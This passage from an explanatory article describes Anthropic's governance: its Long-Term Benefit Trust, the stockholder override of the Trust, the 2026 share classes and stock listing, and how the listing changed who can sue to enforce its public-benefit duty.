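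OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule on safety than Anthropic's, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, have a continuing role in ensuring that OpenAI keeps its promises. Jennings and Bonta could bargain for those terms because OpenAI had begun as a charity and needed to reorganize the charity's assets. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so no attorney general had the same leverage over it.

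## From the 2021 charter to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the 2026 listing

### A remedy planned in 2021

When Anthropic explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that PBC status did not make directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests. Stockholders hold the formal power over directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so boards have strong reasons to favor profit.

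Anthropic created a different kind of stockholder because the public has no vote on its directors. Trustees who do not profit from the company would vote with the public in mind.

Anthropic had planned a version of the Trust by 2021, when its Series A documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company tested the legal design and looked for suitable members. TIME dates the founders' decision to set up the Trust to 2023. That is consistent with the earlier plan if TIME meant the Trust in its current form, because Anthropic turned the planned committee into a trust with its own class of stock that year. The 2021 plan suggests that the founders never expected PBC status to be enough by itself.

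### How the Trust gained its seats

Anthropic amended its charter in May 2023, when it closed its Series C investment round. The amendment created Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. Only the Trust holds this stock. The amendment also created a board seat for Series C and later investors.

The Trust was to gain that power in stages, electing one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as Morley and colleagues explained. The charter tied these steps to dates and fundraising totals, and Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult. But it raised money quickly, and by May 2024 it expected the Trust to get its second seat that July and its third in November.

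The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, according to AI Lab Watch, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, until May 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, four of them chosen by the Trust. The Amodei siblings and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi, held the other three, so the Trust needed to fill all four of its seats to have a majority.

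The Trust's directors probably did not form a majority of the board until 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in the Trust's seats. Kreps held the remaining seat until resigning in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reports that Liddell joined only in February of that year. The Trust's directors therefore seem to have outnumbered the others for about three months at most before October 2026, when Kreps's seat was still empty. The charter in force at that point let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote on an evenly split board.

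### Who the trustees are and who can hold them to account

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means it serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Most trusts exist for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Trust's purpose matches the company's, and its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances profit, the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit.

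Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce those terms in court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public, although the Trust represents the public on paper.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for information and resources, though the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

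Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major steps. AI Lab Watch found that the charter gives the trustees five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock that carries half or more of the votes. The 2026 charter also requires notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable AI model, according to loops. The trustees could respond by pressing their directors to object or by replacing those directors. Anthropic designed the Trust for extreme situations, in which leaders might be tempted to put being first to market ahead of checking a model for catastrophic risks. It does not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business.

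By October 2026 the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic while in office, but a trustee who might later work there is not fully independent of its management.

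Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The list of trustees supports this view. The original five included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who left in 2024, and none of the four in office in October 2026 became known for work in that field. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which requires good judgment of people more than technical knowledge. But they also have to notice when the board is getting a safety question wrong, and for that they may depend on what the company tells them.

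### Changing the Trust without the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix it. The trustees can agree on changes with the stockholders; before the Trust gained its majority, they could also do so with the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this power a "failsafe", and critics have focused on it.

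Zach Stein-Perlman first raised the problem in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked, and it had not published the size of the supermajority. He later found the numbers in the charter. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's charter rights in either of two ways:

- **Separate votes of three groups.** Until November 2025, this took a majority of the founders' voting stock, of the Series A stock and of the other preferred stock with votes. After that, it took 75% of the founders' stock, half of the Series A stock and 75% of the other preferred stock.
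- **A single vote of all voting stock.** This took 75% until November 2025 and 85% after that.

Such an amendment also needed the support of 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have to agree.

Stein-Perlman thought the first set of thresholds was fairly low. The strength of the second set depended on who held the voting stock, which he did not know. He was more worried about the trust agreement, a separate document, unpublished at the time, that might give stockholders an easier way to bypass the trustees. He said he had no legal expertise. He had found no major problem in the charter, and he counted that as a small point in Anthropic's favor.

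TIME raised a related fear that Amazon and Google, which had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic, might use the failsafe to force a change. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, replied that this was impossible because neither company held voting shares, so neither could count toward a supermajority. The same was true of holders of Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought.

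Israel's reply covers the legal risk from Amazon and Google, but not the founders and investors who did have votes. A company can also apply pressure without voting. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute told TIME that if Anthropic ran short of money, its board might feel obliged to accept a big technology company's terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts Anthropic published in 2026 allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

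### The share structure of 2026

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026. It remained a PBC and kept the Trust, but reorganized its stock into five classes. The table draws on the filing and on *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
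| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

The Class F share lets the founders elect every director the Trust does not elect. This apparently includes the seat Anthropic had reserved for later investors in 2023. Public stockholders can vote, but Anthropic warned them that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

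Founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version separates voting power from financial stake more completely than most. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, but could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. As the founders give away their stock, they will have less financial incentive to put profit first, but also less financial incentive to run the company well.

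If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiration date, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave.

The new structure makes it harder for outsiders to end the company's PBC status. The board would have to propose the change, and the Trust elects most of the board. The founders hold most of the votes on such a proposal. Public stockholders therefore could not end PBC status even if they all wanted to. They also could not stop the Trust's directors and the founders from ending it together, unless the charter requires more than the statute's simple majority.

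Much the same is true of takeovers, such as the Twitter deal that the law professor Stavros Gadinis described. A bidder for Anthropic could buy every Class A share on the market and still have only 49.9% of the general votes. The founders' share is now the main barrier to an unwelcome buyer, and the PBC form mainly protects the directors from a lawsuit afterward.

The Trust is less secure against insiders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which is meant to represent everyone else. Employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which they lose if they join a competitor. On this reading, they would have a vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023 when they pressed its board to bring back Sam Altman. Many of Anthropic's employees also own valuable stock, so they would not be neutral judges of a decision that cost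 the company money.

Anthropic became more open about these arrangements. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic then attached the trust and founder agreements to its registration statement, so investors can now read the kind of document Stein-Perlman had wanted to see.

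In the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark tension with profit. Anthropic's share structure protects such a commitment well against outside investors, but only as long as the founders and the Trust still want to keep it.

### What the listing changed for lawsuits

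On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and expected them to begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic reported selling a total of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that it was the largest stock market debut ever and that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

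The listing greatly increased the number of people who can sue over the balancing requirement. While Anthropic was private, section 367 required plaintiffs to hold at least 2% of the shares, so even one of its founders, with around 1.4%, could not have sued alone. Now that the company is listed, holding shares worth $2 million is enough.

Two percent of a $1.5 trillion company is worth $30 billion, so the listing cut the minimum stake by a factor of about 15,000, to $2 million. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares. Stockholders can combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would just qualify.

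An advocacy group with $2 million could now buy enough stock to sue to enforce Anthropic's public purpose, which no outsider could realistically have done before. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf generally must have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision, so the group would have to buy them in advance. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety can use the same lower threshold.

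The listing makes it much easier to sue but hardly improves the chance of winning, because either kind of plaintiff would still face the safe harbor, under which stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock lost in *Drakes Landing*.

### Anthropic's report on its public benefit

A stockholder who wanted to show that the board had neglected the public would first need evidence. The statement due to stockholders every two years under section 366 could provide some, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one in its first years.

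Anthropic has since published its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, which ends with a commentary from the Trust, and plans to publish one every year. The report's web page connects it to the company's duty as a PBC to balance interests. Anthropic does not say there whether the report also serves as its section 366 statement. Either way, publishing every year would go beyond the legal minimum.

Anthropic measures its progress against five goals, which it calls pillars:

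- AI developers solve the technical problems of AI safety.
- Safe practices become universal, with laws to back them up.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

These goals are much more detailed than the charter's phrase "the long-term benefit of humanity", and they give critics something to check. But most of them describe the state of the whole world, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic's board had failed to meet one. Daniela Amodei concedes in the foreword that the company controls the outcome only in some areas and depends on others in the rest.

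Amodei also writes that she would not expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress "on faith". Her evidence includes more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people found in widely used software with Claude's help, and faster reporting on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These benefits are real, but they come from people using Anthropic's product, so in these cases serving the public does not conflict with making money.

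Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their safeguards as they face more competition, including from Chinese models that answer almost anything. The other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so there are few precedents. Stockholders would learn more about how the board balances its duties from a record of the products Anthropic delayed for safety reasons, and the revenue it gave up by doing so, than from a list of good uses for Claude.
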